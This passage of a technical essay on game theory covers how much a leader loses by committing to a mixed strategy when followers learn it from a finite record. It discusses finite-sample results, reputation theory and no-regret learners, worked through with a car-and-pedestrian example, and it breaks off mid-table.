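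Muthukumar and Sahai also searched for the best p by brute force and found that their construction came close to it even for small N. The construction matters more in larger games, where finding the exact optimum for a finite record is NP-hard. In these games, the strategies that draw the desired response form a region with flat sides, and the full-information optimum is one of its corners. Muthukumar and Sahai move the strategy inwards from that corner and fit an ellipsoid to the nearby sides, so that a follower whose estimate falls within the ellipsoid still gives the desired response. Once the leader has computed its full-information optimum, this takes almost no extra computation.

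The guarantee requires that the region have an interior and that N exceed m by a factor that depends on the region's shape. A sharply pointed corner makes that factor larger, since a strategy can be some way from the tip and still be very close to a side. The leader must also know the follower's payoffs, because they determine where the sides are.

To test whether the problem is typical, the two researchers simulated random security games in which a defender protects one of five targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. For each target, they drew each side's reward for a good outcome uniformly between 0 and 1 and its penalty for a bad one uniformly between −1 and 0. The full-information optimum did badly on average. They report that it also did badly in most individual games, because it was very likely to lie on a boundary between the attacker's responses. The shifted commitments did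 better even with very long records, and their shortfall shrank at about the predicted rate of 1/√N.

### Variance and distance

For a leader with two actions, a simple approximation separates the two explanations. Let θ be the switching point. The follower usually responds correctly once p is z standard errors away from θ, where a larger z means a smaller chance of a misreading. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the number of observations needed is roughly

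n ≈ p(1 − p)z² / (p − θ)².

The numerator contains the variance of a single action, and the denominator contains the squared distance to the switching point. For a car with θ = 0.5, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces n from 24z² to 0.56z², or about 43-fold. The variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09, which accounts for a factor of 2.7. The distance grows from 0.1 to 0.4, which accounts for a factor of 16 when squared.

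The distance can also change when the car doesn't. If the jaywalking fine rises from 1 to 1.6, crossing is worth only 0.4 to the pedestrian, so waiting is better whenever 2p > 0.4 and the switching point moves to 0.2. If the fine falls to 0.4 instead, the switching point moves to 0.8. The last column below uses z = 1.645, which corresponds to a misreading about one time in twenty. The normal approximation is crude for the smallest numbers.

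| p | θ | Variance | Distance | Observations needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 24 |

The car with p = 0.6 is equally random in both of its rows, but pedestrians need only one-sixteenth as many observations when θ is 0.2. Pedestrians can take six times as long to learn whether to cross in front of a car that stops 90% of the time as in front of one that stops 60% of the time.

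For a car with p = 0.6, lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.2 also raises the average return after three observations from −0.61 to 0.54. The pedestrian's margin, the amount they lose by choosing their second-best response to the car's true strategy, rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A larger margin also protects the car from mistakes that have nothing to do with inference. Even when they know p, softmax pedestrians with λ = 5 cross 27% of the time at a margin of 0.2, but only 2% of the time at a margin of 0.8.

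Distance doesn't always matter more than variance. After a single observation, the observed frequency is either 0 or 1, so any switching point in between gives the same chance of a misreading, 1 − p. The car with p = 0.6 then averages −0.80 whether θ is 0.5 or 0.2. Variance also matters more close to a pure strategy. With θ = 0.5, going from p = 0.9 to p = 0.99 cuts the variance about ninefold but increases the squared distance by only half, although by then pedestrians need so few observations that needing fewer hardly matters. The formula also leaves out the car's loss from a misreading, which is 10(1 − p), or 4 at p = 0.6 and 1 at p = 0.9.

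Karabag and colleagues largely accept the arithmetic. Their bound for rational followers contains the same ratio of variance to squared distance, and they attribute the slow learning in their hard example to near-optimal strategies lying close to the point where the follower changes its response. The disagreement is about which quantity the leader should try to change.

Muthukumar and Sahai also raise the possibility of lowering the variance of the record without changing p. For example, a car might stop exactly three times in every five meetings, in random order. A pedestrian who counted five meetings would then always see a frequency of 0.6, whereas independent draws mislead such a pedestrian 32% of the time. But a pedestrian who noticed the quota could sometimes predict the last meetings of each block, which is a milder form of the problem with strict alternation.

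### When being misread helps the leader

In a zero-sum game, a misreading can't hurt a leader that plays its optimal strategy, and may help the leader a lot. Muthukumar and Sahai give an example in which the leader again plays its first action with probability p, and the follower has three responses that leave the leader with p, 1 − p or 3 − 4p. The follower picks whichever is smallest, so the leader's best commitment is p = 1/2, which earns 1/2.

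After one observation, the follower estimates p as either 0 or 1, though its true value is 1/2. If the estimate is 0, the follower chooses the response that gives the leader p, so the leader gets its usual 1/2. If the estimate is 1, the follower chooses the response that gives the leader 3 − 4p. That would be very good for the follower if p were 1, but at the true value the leader gets 1. The leader therefore averages 3/4. It gains this advantage only when the estimate is above 2/3, which becomes less likely with more data. The average advantage falls to about 0.09 after ten observations and 0.0002 after a hundred.

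A third example combines both effects. The full-information optimum is again p = 1/2 with a return of 1/2. If the follower slightly overestimates p, the leader gets 0, but if the estimate is 5/7 or more, the leader gets 1. The leader averages 3/4 after one observation. From eight observations onwards its average is no higher than 1/2, and it eventually settles at 1/4. The large overestimates that help the leader disappear as observations accumulate, but even a tiny overestimate is enough to hurt it.

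Muthukumar and Sahai prove that no leader strategy, even one chosen to be misread, can beat the Stackelberg value by more than Cn√(m/N), where n is the number of follower responses and C depends on the game. The follower makes a particular mistake often only if the leader's strategy is close to the boundary where that response becomes correct. At the boundary, the Stackelberg value already assumes that the follower picks whichever tied response the leader prefers, so the leader can gain only in proportion to its distance from the boundary. At distances well beyond 1/√N, the mistake becomes rare. The bound can be very loose for short records because of C, and the zero-sum leader's gain of 1/4 after one observation is half of its Stackelberg value.

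The cap applies to the best achievable return. A badly chosen strategy can still gain a lot from confusion while staying far below the Stackelberg value. In the driving study, the cars that usually drive on gained a lot from confusion.

According to Muthukumar and Sahai, *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal against Diligent Attackers* (Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab and Ariel Procaccia, 2014) showed that a defender in a zero-sum security game can keep its ordinary Stackelberg commitment and still be close to optimal against an attacker with limited observations. The two-action example in which a value of 1/2 falls to 0 is also essentially Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia's.

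Karabag and colleagues extend the idea to games that are almost zero-sum or almost cooperative. They split the payoffs into a shared part, (A + B)/2, and an opposed part, (A − B)/2. Let α_c be the difference between the largest and smallest entries of the shared part, and α_z the same difference for the opposed part. From the second interaction onwards, the leader can earn at least the full-information optimum minus 2α_c by playing the mixture that keeps the follower's payoff as low as possible, since any misreading then only lowers that payoff further.

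The leader can also earn at least the full-information optimum minus 2α_z by always playing its part of the outcome that the follower likes best, provided that the follower has a unique highest payoff and an unbiased estimate. This strategy is pure, so the follower reads it correctly after one action. The leader loses little by using it because the two players want nearly the same thing.

A leader can thus randomise heavily and still be safe in a nearly competitive game, and it has little reason to randomise in a nearly cooperative one. Neither guarantee helps the car. With each player's payoffs rescaled to a range of 1, α_c is 0.65 and α_z is 0.75, so the guarantees allow losses of 1.3 and 1.5, more than the car's entire payoff range. The car and the pedestrian have partly shared and partly opposed interests, and in games like this a misreading can cause a large loss.

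### A leader that does not know the switching point

Reducing randomness is still the simpler rule for a leader that doesn't know where the switching point is. This is the main reply Karabag and colleagues could make.

The car game gives this reply some support. Suppose the developer considers every switching point between 0 and 1 equally likely, and pedestrians know p exactly. The car is on the wrong side with probability 1 − p, so its expected return is (1 − p)(2 − 10(1 − p)). This is highest at p = 0.9, where the return is 0.10. The same p is best against a pedestrian who has seen a single action. The developer's uncertainty about the switching point therefore favours a less random strategy, even when the pedestrian has nothing to infer.

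However, if the developer knows that the switching point is between 0.4 and 0.6, the best choice against the same informed pedestrians becomes p = 0.6, which earns 0.80. The rule alone also doesn't settle whether the car should always stop or never stop, since both policies are deterministic.

In the random-game simulations by Karabag and colleagues, deterministic strategies were ahead for about 45 interactions. These simulations don't test this reply, because the search for those strategies used the follower's payoffs, and a leader who knew those payoffs could also have moved its mixture away from the follower's switching point. Neither team compared deterministic strategies with adjusted mixtures on the same games.

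Real pedestrians presumably also differ in how much they mind a fine, so a car would face many switching points rather than a single one to avoid. The share of pedestrians who cross would then change gradually with p. A developer could still estimate that response without learning anyone's payoffs, by trying several stopping probabilities and recording how often people cross.

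## The case from reputation theory that a patient leader loses little

For a car that meets thousands of pedestrians, one misreading hardly matters. Its developer needs to know how many there will be in total, relative to the number of meetings. Reputation theory, a branch of economics, is fairly reassuring on this. If the leader keeps to a fixed strategy away from the switching point, and followers consider that possible from the start, the expected number of misreadings is finite however long the game lasts. Such a leader loses almost nothing if it cares enough about the future.

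### Pure commitments

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, study a long-lived leader that faces a new follower in every round. Each follower has seen the record of all earlier rounds but plays only once, so it best-responds to what it expects in that round. Followers assign probability μ to the leader being a commitment type, which is bound to one fixed strategy. The leader may instead be strategic and maximize its payoff. A payoff one round later is worth δ times as much to the leader, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. The leader's horizon, the number of upcoming rounds it cares about, is roughly 1/(1 − δ).

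Suppose pedestrians initially think there is a 1% chance that a car is the commitment type, which always stops. Each time they think a stop is at most 50% likely and the car stops, Bayes' rule at least doubles that probability. Six doublings take it from 1% to 64%, and a seventh would take it above 100%. Pedestrians facing a car that always stops can therefore give a stop a 50% chance or less at most six times, whatever they believe about strategic cars. More generally, Manea (2016) shows in *Reputation* that if the follower initially assigns probability μ to the commitment type, it can assign the committed action a probability of π or less in at most ln μ / ln π rounds.

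A strategic leader can always imitate the commitment type, so no equilibrium can give it less than imitation would. If the follower responds wrongly in at most κ rounds, the worst case is that these rounds come first. The leader's average payoff is then at least

δ^κ u* + (1 − δ^κ) u_min,

where u* is its payoff when the follower best-responds to the commitment and u_min is the worst payoff the committed action can bring. As δ approaches 1, this approaches u*.

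Always stopping earns the car 0, no more than it gets without commitment, so a different game illustrates the result better. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) uses the example of a firm that chooses high or low effort and a customer who chooses a customised or a standard product. High effort earns the firm 2 if the customer picks the customised product and 0 otherwise, and low effort earns it 1 more in either case. The customer wants the customised product only if high effort is more likely than not. In a single round, the firm therefore chooses low effort, the customer buys the standard product and the firm earns 1. But if customers believe there is a 1% chance that the firm is one that always chooses high effort, a strategic firm's average payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game is at least 2δ⁶. This is 1.88 for δ = 0.99 and 1.06 for δ = 0.9.

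### A budget for prediction errors

The car gains from commitment only if it mixes, so the relevant result is the 1992 extension in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*. In that model, followers see an outcome whose distribution depends on the leader's strategy. The outcome can be a noisy report of a pure action or the action drawn from a mixture. The main condition is that the outcomes statistically identify the strategy, meaning that no other strategy produces the same distribution. A record of stops meets this condition because cars with different values of p stop with different frequencies.

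The doubling argument no longer works, because the probability of the commitment type can now fall as well as rise. Suppose the commitment type stops with p = 0.6 and the next pedestrian expects a stop with probability 0.5. A stop multiplies the probability of the commitment type by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a failure to stop multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the car stops with p = 0.6, the logarithm of this probability rises by 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201 per meeting on average. If the car and the commitment type both always stop, and the pedestrian still expects a stop with probability 0.5, it rises by ln 2 = 0.693.

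These averages are relative entropies. If a car stops with probability p and the pedestrian expects q, the relative entropy is

d(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Relative entropy is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so it measures how wrong the pedestrian's prediction is. Gossner's *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (2011) uses it in place of the more technical probability arguments in the 1992 proof, and Mailath and Samuelson set out a three-step version.

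The proof first bounds the relative entropy for predicting the whole record of meetings. Pedestrians give the committed car a prior probability of μ, so the probability they assign to any record is at least μ times the probability that the committed car would produce it. The log of the ratio of the car's probability to the pedestrians' is therefore at most ln(1/μ). The relative entropy is the average of this log, so it is also at most ln(1/μ).

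By the chain rule, the error in predicting a whole record equals the sum of the expected errors in predicting each action from the ones before it. The pedestrians' total expected error is therefore at most ln(1/μ), however many meetings there are. For μ = 1%, this bound is 4.61.

Finally, a pedestrian crosses only if they expect the car to stop with probability one half or less. A prediction that low uses up at least d(p‖½) of the budget. The expected number of misread meetings is therefore at most

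ln(1/μ) / d(p‖½).

| Stopping probability p | d(p‖½) | Expected misread meetings, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 23,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.0201 | 229 |
| 0.75 | 0.131 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 6.6 |

The bound holds in every equilibrium and doesn't depend on which other types pedestrians consider possible. The prior matters little because the bound depends only on its logarithm. If pedestrians give the commitment type a one-in-a-million chance instead of 1%, the bounds only triple.

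A pedestrian who only counts stops and non-stops would do much better than the bound. If the car stops with probability p above one half, the expected number of meetings in which the pedestrian has seen more non-stops than stops is (1 − p)/(2p − 1)², even if the game never ends. For p = 0.6 this is 10, or 14 including meetings after the first in which the counts are tied.

The bound is so much higher because it also covers sceptical pedestrians. Suppose they assign 1% probability to a car with p = 0.6 and 99% to one that stops 49% of the time. They will not cross until they expect a stop more often than not, which requires the first car's probability to exceed 1/11. If the car really has p = 0.6, evidence accumulating at the average rate takes about 94 meetings to raise the probability that far.

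Noise in the record has the same effect as randomness in the policy. If pedestrians mistake one action for the other 10% of the time, a car that always stops appears to stop 90% of the time, and the bound rises from 6.6 to 12.5, the same as for a car with p = 0.9 whose actions they see perfectly.

The proof assumes that followers update by Bayes' rule, which one can't take for granted with people or with language models.

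### How patient the car must be

Each misreading costs the car 10(1 − p) on average. Its average return over the whole game is therefore at least

2(1 − p) − (1 − δ) · 10(1 − p) · ln(1/μ) / d(p‖½).

For p = 0.6 and μ = 1%, the total loss is at most 229 × 4, or about 915. To keep the average loss per meeting below 0.1, the car needs a horizon of about 9,150 meetings, which corresponds to δ = 0.99989. For p = 0.9, where the car loses only 1 per misreading, a horizon of 125 meetings is enough. For p = 0.51, it needs about 1.1 million meetings.

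Patience depends on how often meetings take place. If a developer discounts the future by 5% a year and the car meets 1,000 pedestrians a year, the horizon is 20,000 meetings, and the car with p = 0.6 loses at most 0.05. With one meeting a week, the car could lose up to 0.88, more than the 0.80 it could earn, so it might have done better by always stopping.

These figures also depend on every pedestrian knowing the car's whole record. If pedestrians knew only about their own few meetings with the car, it would have to build its reputation separately with each person. A developer with many identical cars can build one reputation for all of them, provided that pedestrians pool what they see and know that the cars run the same software.

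For each horizon, the formula also gives the stopping probability with the best guaranteed return, assuming pedestrians believe there is a 1% chance that the leader is a commitment type that stops with that probability.

| Horizon in meetings | Best p | Guaranteed average return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

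### Why the limit agrees with the finite-record results

Muthukumar and Sahai likewise found that a leader should stay further from the switching point when followers have seen less. The two approaches agree because relative entropy is roughly 2(p − ½)² when p is close to ½. Followers may therefore misread a car with p = ½ + ε in up to about ln(1/μ)/(2ε²) meetings. The number of observations needed in Karabag and colleagues' hard example also grows like 1/ε².

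The results seem to conflict only because they take limits in a different order. The 1992 theorem fixes the leader's strategy and then makes the leader more patient, so a fixed number of misreadings has less and less weight. The finite-record results fix the number of observations and then move the strategy towards the switching point, so the number of misreadings grows without limit. Both results apply to the same car, but with a horizon of 1,000 meetings, the reputation bound gives no useful guarantee when p = 0.51.

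Even when the leader is patient, the follower's responses still tie at p = ½. Reputation theorists assume that the follower then picks the response that is worse for the leader. Mailath and Samuelson note that under this assumption there is typically no best mixed commitment, though some mixtures give the leader a payoff arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value. The theorem therefore requires followers to give some probability to commitment types arbitrarily close to the ideal mixture.

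The reputation bound follows the same pattern as the earlier comparison of four cars, because relative entropy depends on both p and the switching point. With μ = 1%, moving the switching point from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the bound for p = 0.6 from 229 misread meetings to 12. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the bound for p = 0.9 from 12.5 to 126.

### Cheating on the coin

The theorem guarantees the leader a payoff, but it doesn't imply that a strategic leader will keep to the mixture. Wolitzky (2024) makes the same point about pure commitments in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*: the leader could earn the guaranteed amount by imitating the commitment type, but may earn more by doing something else.

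A leader with a mixed strategy can easily deviate from it, because no single action exposes the change unless the leader has to prove how it made the draw. Suppose a car with a reputation for p = 0.6 secretly lowers p to 0.55. While pedestrians still wait, it gains 0.1 per meeting. Evidence of the change builds up at only d(0.55‖0.6) = 0.005 per meeting, so pedestrians need about 450 meetings before the record favours 0.55 by ten to one. In general, the gain from a small deviation is proportional to its size, but the evidence against the leader is proportional to the square of its size, so very small deviations do almost no harm to the leader's reputation.

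Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that such deviations eventually destroy a strategic leader's reputation, meaning that the probability the follower assigns to the commitment type tends to zero. Their theorem applies when the follower sees noisy outcomes that identify the leader's strategy, every outcome is always possible, and the follower has a single best response to the commitment. It also requires that the leader would rather deviate once the follower plays that response.

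The proof works by contradiction. Suppose followers never learned whether the leader was committed or strategic. Both types would then have to behave alike in the long run, so followers would settle on the best response to the commitment. By then they would have seen so many outcomes that one more could hardly change their minds. A strategic leader would therefore deviate, and followers would expect it to. The two types would then behave differently after all, and followers could tell them apart from the record.

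This result holds for mixed commitments even when followers see every action perfectly, because each action is only a noisy signal of the probabilities behind it. A strategic leader can keep a reputation for a pure strategy indefinitely under perfect observation, since any deviation would expose it at once. Randomness makes the strategic leader's deviations hard to detect, so the leader eventually loses its reputation, a harm separate from estimation error.

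Cripps and colleagues show that play converges to an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows that the leader is strategic. The strategic car's payoff in that equilibrium is 0, however patient the car is. Let V be the car's highest equilibrium payoff in that game. Pedestrians wait only if the car stops at least half the time, so the car must be willing to stop. Stopping earns it 0 now and at most V on average afterwards, so V can't be more than δV. Because δ < 1, V can't be positive.

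The 1992 guarantee still holds, because it concerns the average payoff from the start of the game. Most of that average comes from roughly the first 1/(1 − δ) rounds, and the reputation may not fade until long after that. In one version of the firm-and-customer game with noisy signals, a patient firm averages more than 1.75 from the start, yet with probability close to one it eventually puts in low effort every round. The fading matters more to customers who arrive late, or to an analyst who doesn't know how long the relationship has lasted.

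A car whose software fixes p doesn't lose its reputation in this way, because it never deviates. Even a strategic leader's reputation can last if followers have a reason to keep doubting. Wolitzky describes a result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson for games in which, each round, a new leader drawn from the original prior replaces the old one with small probability ρ. The payoff guarantee then applies at every point in the game, with ln(1/(ρμ)) in place of ln(1/μ). For μ = 1% and ρ = 0.1%, the error budget rises from 4.6 to 11.5. Software updates might have a similar effect if the public thinks that each one could bring in a developer policy of keeping to p, but an update that everyone expects to make the car more aggressive would not.

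### What the record cannot teach

A follower may predict the leader's actions correctly and still not know how to respond. *Reputation for playing mixed actions* (Pei, 2022) studies leaders who privately know something that affects followers' payoffs, such as whether a product is safe. There, even a little randomness in the commitment can greatly lower the leader's guaranteed payoff.

In his example, customers want the good product if the firm is the commitment type, but a different mediocre product for each of two other kinds of firm. Each of these other kinds starts out 2.5 times as likely as the commitment type. When the commitment type makes a high effort with probability 7/8 and an intermediate effort with probability 1/8, customers switch to a mediocre product once the matching kind of firm is more than 2.56 times as likely as the commitment type.

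Suppose one of the other kinds always begins with high effort and the remaining one with intermediate effort. High effort then raises the first kind's ratio to 2.5 ÷ (7/8) = 2.86, and intermediate effort raises the other kind's ratio to 2.5 ÷ (1/8) = 20. Either action in the mixture therefore makes one of the wrong explanations more likely. In this equilibrium a patient firm earns only about 0.5, although the commitment would be worth 1.125 if customers knew they faced the committed firm.

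With a commitment to pure high effort, neither ratio could have risen, because no other firm can choose high effort more often than one that always does. The patient firm would then earn at least 1 in every equilibrium. Pei shows that equilibria in which the firm earns about 0.75 exist however small the probability of intermediate effort is, as long as it is positive.

He also proves that a patient leader can still secure its mixed commitment payoff if followers' doubts about their own payoffs are small enough. The leader may have to choose its actions selectively, in roughly the right proportions, instead of drawing them independently. The car game as it stands doesn't have this problem, but it might if the manufacturer knew something that changed what pedestrians should do, such as how well the brakes work in the rain.

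In *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, Deb and Ishii (2025) consider followers who don't know how the signals they see relate to the leader's actions. Their example is a firm with an eco-friendly label that customers don't know whether to trust. Good behaviour with one kind of label can look exactly like bad behaviour with another, and more data doesn't help customers tell them apart.

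The same can happen to the car. Suppose pedestrians rely on an app that either records every meeting correctly or wrongly records a quarter of the non-stops as stops, and they don't know which. A record of 60% stops could come from a car with p = 0.6 and a correct app, or from a car with p = 0.47 and a faulty one. Pedestrians should wait for the first car and cross in front of the second, but they can't tell the two apart from the record, however many meetings it covers.

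Deb and Ishii show that a patient leader may not be protected in such cases even if followers believe it might be a type that always plays the ideal strategy. The leader is safe if followers also consider a type that keeps switching between actions that show how the signals work and actions that earn the Stackelberg payoff. Here the car could show whether the app works by driving on every time for a while, because a correct app would then record no stops and a faulty one would record stops 25% of the time. But pedestrians would sometimes step out during that phase, and the car would lose 8 each time. The type has to repeat its demonstrations indefinitely, because one long demonstration followed by a permanent switch to the ideal strategy is not generally enough.

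Followers may also see what the leader does but not what it is reacting to. Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*, study a leader that receives private signals before it acts. This leader can build a reputation for how often it takes each action, but not necessarily for when it takes it. For example, if the road is wet 60% of the time, a car that stops whenever the road is wet stops as often as one that stops at random with 60% probability.

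Information from outside the game can also weaken the guarantee. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model in which followers also receive a public hint about the leader's type in every round. If the leader is strategic, the hints keep lowering the probability that followers assign to the commitment type, so misreadings can recur forever. In the firm-and-customer game, the guarantee for constant high effort becomes useless once the hints are right more than about 78% of the time. The car with p = 0.6 has much less room for error, and by the same calculation it has no useful guarantee once the hints are right 55% of the time, though it might still do well in practice.

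Sometimes followers stop observing the leader altogether. In another of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, customers first decide whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only after a sale. If nobody buys, nobody learns what the firm would have done, so it can earn 0 forever even though customers think it might be committed to high effort. The same problem applies to an agent that people refuse to deal with.

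### Followers who also plan ahead

Unlike a pedestrian who meets the car once, a company whose software deals with the same agent every day has reason to worry about how the agent will behave next week. This can stop the company from best-responding even when it predicts the agent perfectly.

Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which the follower earns 10 per round from its best response to the leader's usual action and 9 from another response that hurts the leader. With probability 0.1, the leader is a type that punishes the follower forever unless it alternates between the two responses, and a punished follower earns at most 1 per round. The follower averages 9.5 if it alternates, but expects at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 if it always best-responds. It therefore keeps alternating, even though it is certain of the leader's next action, and the leader gets its preferred response only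 half the time. The leader's average payoff can fall from 10 to nearly 1, depending on how much the other response hurts it.

The record can't remove this fear because it covers only the leader's behavior while the follower alternates. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* derives a payoff guarantee for a committed leader when both players care about the future, but this guarantee is generally lower than Fudenberg and Levine's.

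Wolitzky lists some exceptions for a leader that is much more patient than the follower. If the leader's commitment already holds the follower to the lowest payoff that the leader can force on it, punishment can't leave the follower worse off, so it will best-respond. Noise can also help if every outcome remains possible whatever the players do. Followers then occasionally see how the leader reacts to events that would otherwise never occur, so they learn its whole strategy instead of only its usual actions.

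## Followers that run no-regret learning algorithms

The reputation bound assumes that pedestrians start with beliefs about the car and revise them by Bayes' rule. A lot of software instead keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far and shifts towards the actions with the highest totals. A leader can still earn nearly its Stackelberg value from such a follower by playing a fixed mixture, and the number of meetings this takes depends largely on the follower's margin. But a leader that changes its play over time can mislead the follower, and may then earn more than the Stackelberg value.

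### External regret and the Hedge algorithm

External regret is how much more a learner would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, given what the other player did. An algorithm is no-regret if its external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, however the other player behaves.

The frequency-counting pedestrian fails this test. Suppose they wait when the tally is tied, and the car alternates between driving on and stopping. The pedestrian waits when the car drives on and crosses when it stops, so their average payoff is 0.5, although always waiting or always crossing would have given them 1. Hartline's *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a short proof that every deterministic learner has this weakness, because an opponent that can predict the learner's next action can give that action a payoff of zero. A no-regret follower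 therefore has to randomise too.

Hedge, also known as exponential weights, is one of the simplest no-regret algorithms. For each action j, it computes U(j), the total payoff the action would have earned if the learner had played it in every earlier round. It gives the action a weight of exp(ηU(j)), where η is the learning rate, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight.

In this example, the learning rate is set so that each unit of payoff doubles an action's weight. The pedestrian starts with a weight of 1 on each action and waits with probability 1/2. If the car stops, waiting would have earned 2 and crossing 1, so the weights on waiting and crossing become 4 and 2, and the pedestrian waits with probability 2/3. After a second stop, the weights are 16 and 4, and the probability is 4/5. If the car then drives on, only crossing would have earned anything, so the weights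 become 16 and 8 and the probability drops back to 2/3. Hedge uses the same tally as the frequency-counter here but responds to it gradually, like a softmax follower whose λ grows with the length of the record.

Doubling a weight for each unit of payoff is much too fast for a long game. *MetaCURL* (2024) gives the standard tuning, a learning rate of √(8 ln K / T) for K actions, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1. This keeps the regret at or below √((T/2) ln K), which is 58.9 for two actions and 10,000 rounds. The pedestrian's payoffs span 2 rather than 1, so the bound doubles to 117.7. Each unit of payoff then raises a weight by only 1.2%, and a pedestrian who meets a car with p = 0.6 typically crosses 44% of the time after 100 meetings and 9% of the time after 1,000.

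### Regret divided by margin

If the car keeps to a fixed p above one half, the pedestrian's margin is 2p − 1. A pedestrian who crosses N times therefore ends up N(2p − 1) behind someone who always waits, on average. Their regret is at least that much, so a regret of at most R allows at most

N ≤ R / (2p − 1)

crossings on average. Over 10,000 rounds, a pedestrian who uses Hedge crosses at most about 589 times if p = 0.6 and 147 times if p = 0.9.

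Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove the general version. The desired response may only tie for best against the leader's Stackelberg strategy x, so they find another strategy x′ against which it is strictly best, by some margin κ. Such a strategy exists as long as no mixture of the follower's other actions does at least as well against everything the leader might play. If the leader draws each round from (1 − δ)x + δx′, the desired response is best by at least δκ, so a follower with regret R responds wrongly in at most R/(δκ) rounds. As T grows, the leader's average return comes within a multiple of δ of the Stackelberg value, and the leader can make δ as small as it likes. In the car game, x means stopping half the time, x′ means always stopping, κ is 1 and δ is 2p − 1.

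The only property of the follower that the proof uses is its regret. The leader's variance doesn't appear in the bound, as the four cars from the earlier comparison illustrate. The last column shows roughly how many crossings to expect when the pedestrian uses Hedge with the standard learning rate for 10,000 rounds.

| p | Switching point | Stochasticity level | Margin | Crossings, at most | Expected crossings |
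| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 589 | 301 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.8 | 147 | 74 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 147 | 74 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.2 | 589 | 297 |

Cars with the same margin cause almost the same number of crossings, even when one is far more random. Sampling noise causes only about six of the 301 crossings in the first row, and the slow learning rate causes the rest. A pedestrian who simply counts would misread this car far less often, but would have no protection against a car that alternates.

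So variance drops out partly because Hedge learns slowly enough for the noise to average out. In *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018) study Hedge with a learning rate that starts high and falls as 1/√t. If the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the best of M ≥ 3 actions beats the others by Δ on average, Hedge's regret never exceeds (4 ln M + 25)/Δ, however long the game lasts. With a constant learning rate, regret still grows like √T over T rounds. For a pedestrian with two actions and a car with p = 0.6, a normal approximation gives roughly 70 crossings in total with the falling rate. Mourtada and Gaïffas also show that Δ governs the long-run regret of this version of Hedge, whereas some more adaptive algorithms do better when there is little noise. Against those algorithms, a less random leader might have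 an advantage beyond its margin.

### What the car gives up

Each crossing costs the car 10(1 − p) on average, so its average return over T meetings is at least

(1 − p)(2 − 10R / (T(2p − 1))).

For 10,000 meetings, this is 0.56 at p = 0.6 and 0.19 at p = 0.9. The table shows which stopping probability gives the best guarantee for each length of game.

| Meetings | Best p | Guaranteed average return |
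| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove that a leader with a fixed strategy can get within order √(R/T) of the Stackelberg value, where R bounds the follower's regret over T rounds, and that no strategy can guarantee a better rate in every game they consider. The leader needs to know R but not which algorithm the follower uses. Since Hedge's regret grows like √T, the shortfall shrinks only like T^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. Muthukumar and Sahai's shifted commitments converge almost at the rate 1/√N because their follower's mistakes come only from sampling, whereas a regret bound allows mistakes to fall wherever they hurt the leader most. A follower with average regret d can make mistakes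 in a fraction √d of the rounds, losing √d each time, and the leader might lose its entire payoff in each of those rounds.

Committing is still much better for the car than learning. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) studies two players who both use algorithms with low swap regret, a stronger guarantee explained below. It proves that in almost every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, at least one player would do better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. The car game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. If the car and the pedestrian both learned this way, the car's average return would tend to 0, but by committing it can get close to 1.

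### Leaders that change their play

Like a fixed mixture, a schedule with no randomness can get the car close to the Stackelberg value. Suppose the car stops in the first 5,000 meetings and drives on in the next 5,000. The pedestrian's tally favours waiting until the very end, so a pedestrian who follows it waits in every meeting, and the car averages 1. A pedestrian who uses Hedge sometimes crosses as waiting's lead shrinks, which reduces the car's average to about 0.94. The best fixed mixture earns about 0.68 against the same pedestrian. The schedule works because the pedestrian gives old meetings as much weight as recent ones.

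But the car can't do better than 1 in the long run, because the pedestrian has only two actions. Deng and colleagues prove that a no-regret follower with two actions limits the leader to its Stackelberg value, and that the same is true in constant-sum games. When the follower has three actions, the leader can sometimes earn more.

Their result concerns mean-based learners. An algorithm is mean-based if, for some γ that tends to zero as T grows, it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff is more than γT behind another's. Hedge and several other popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

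In their example, the leader plays Top or Bottom and the follower plays Left, Mid or Right. The leader's payoff comes first, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
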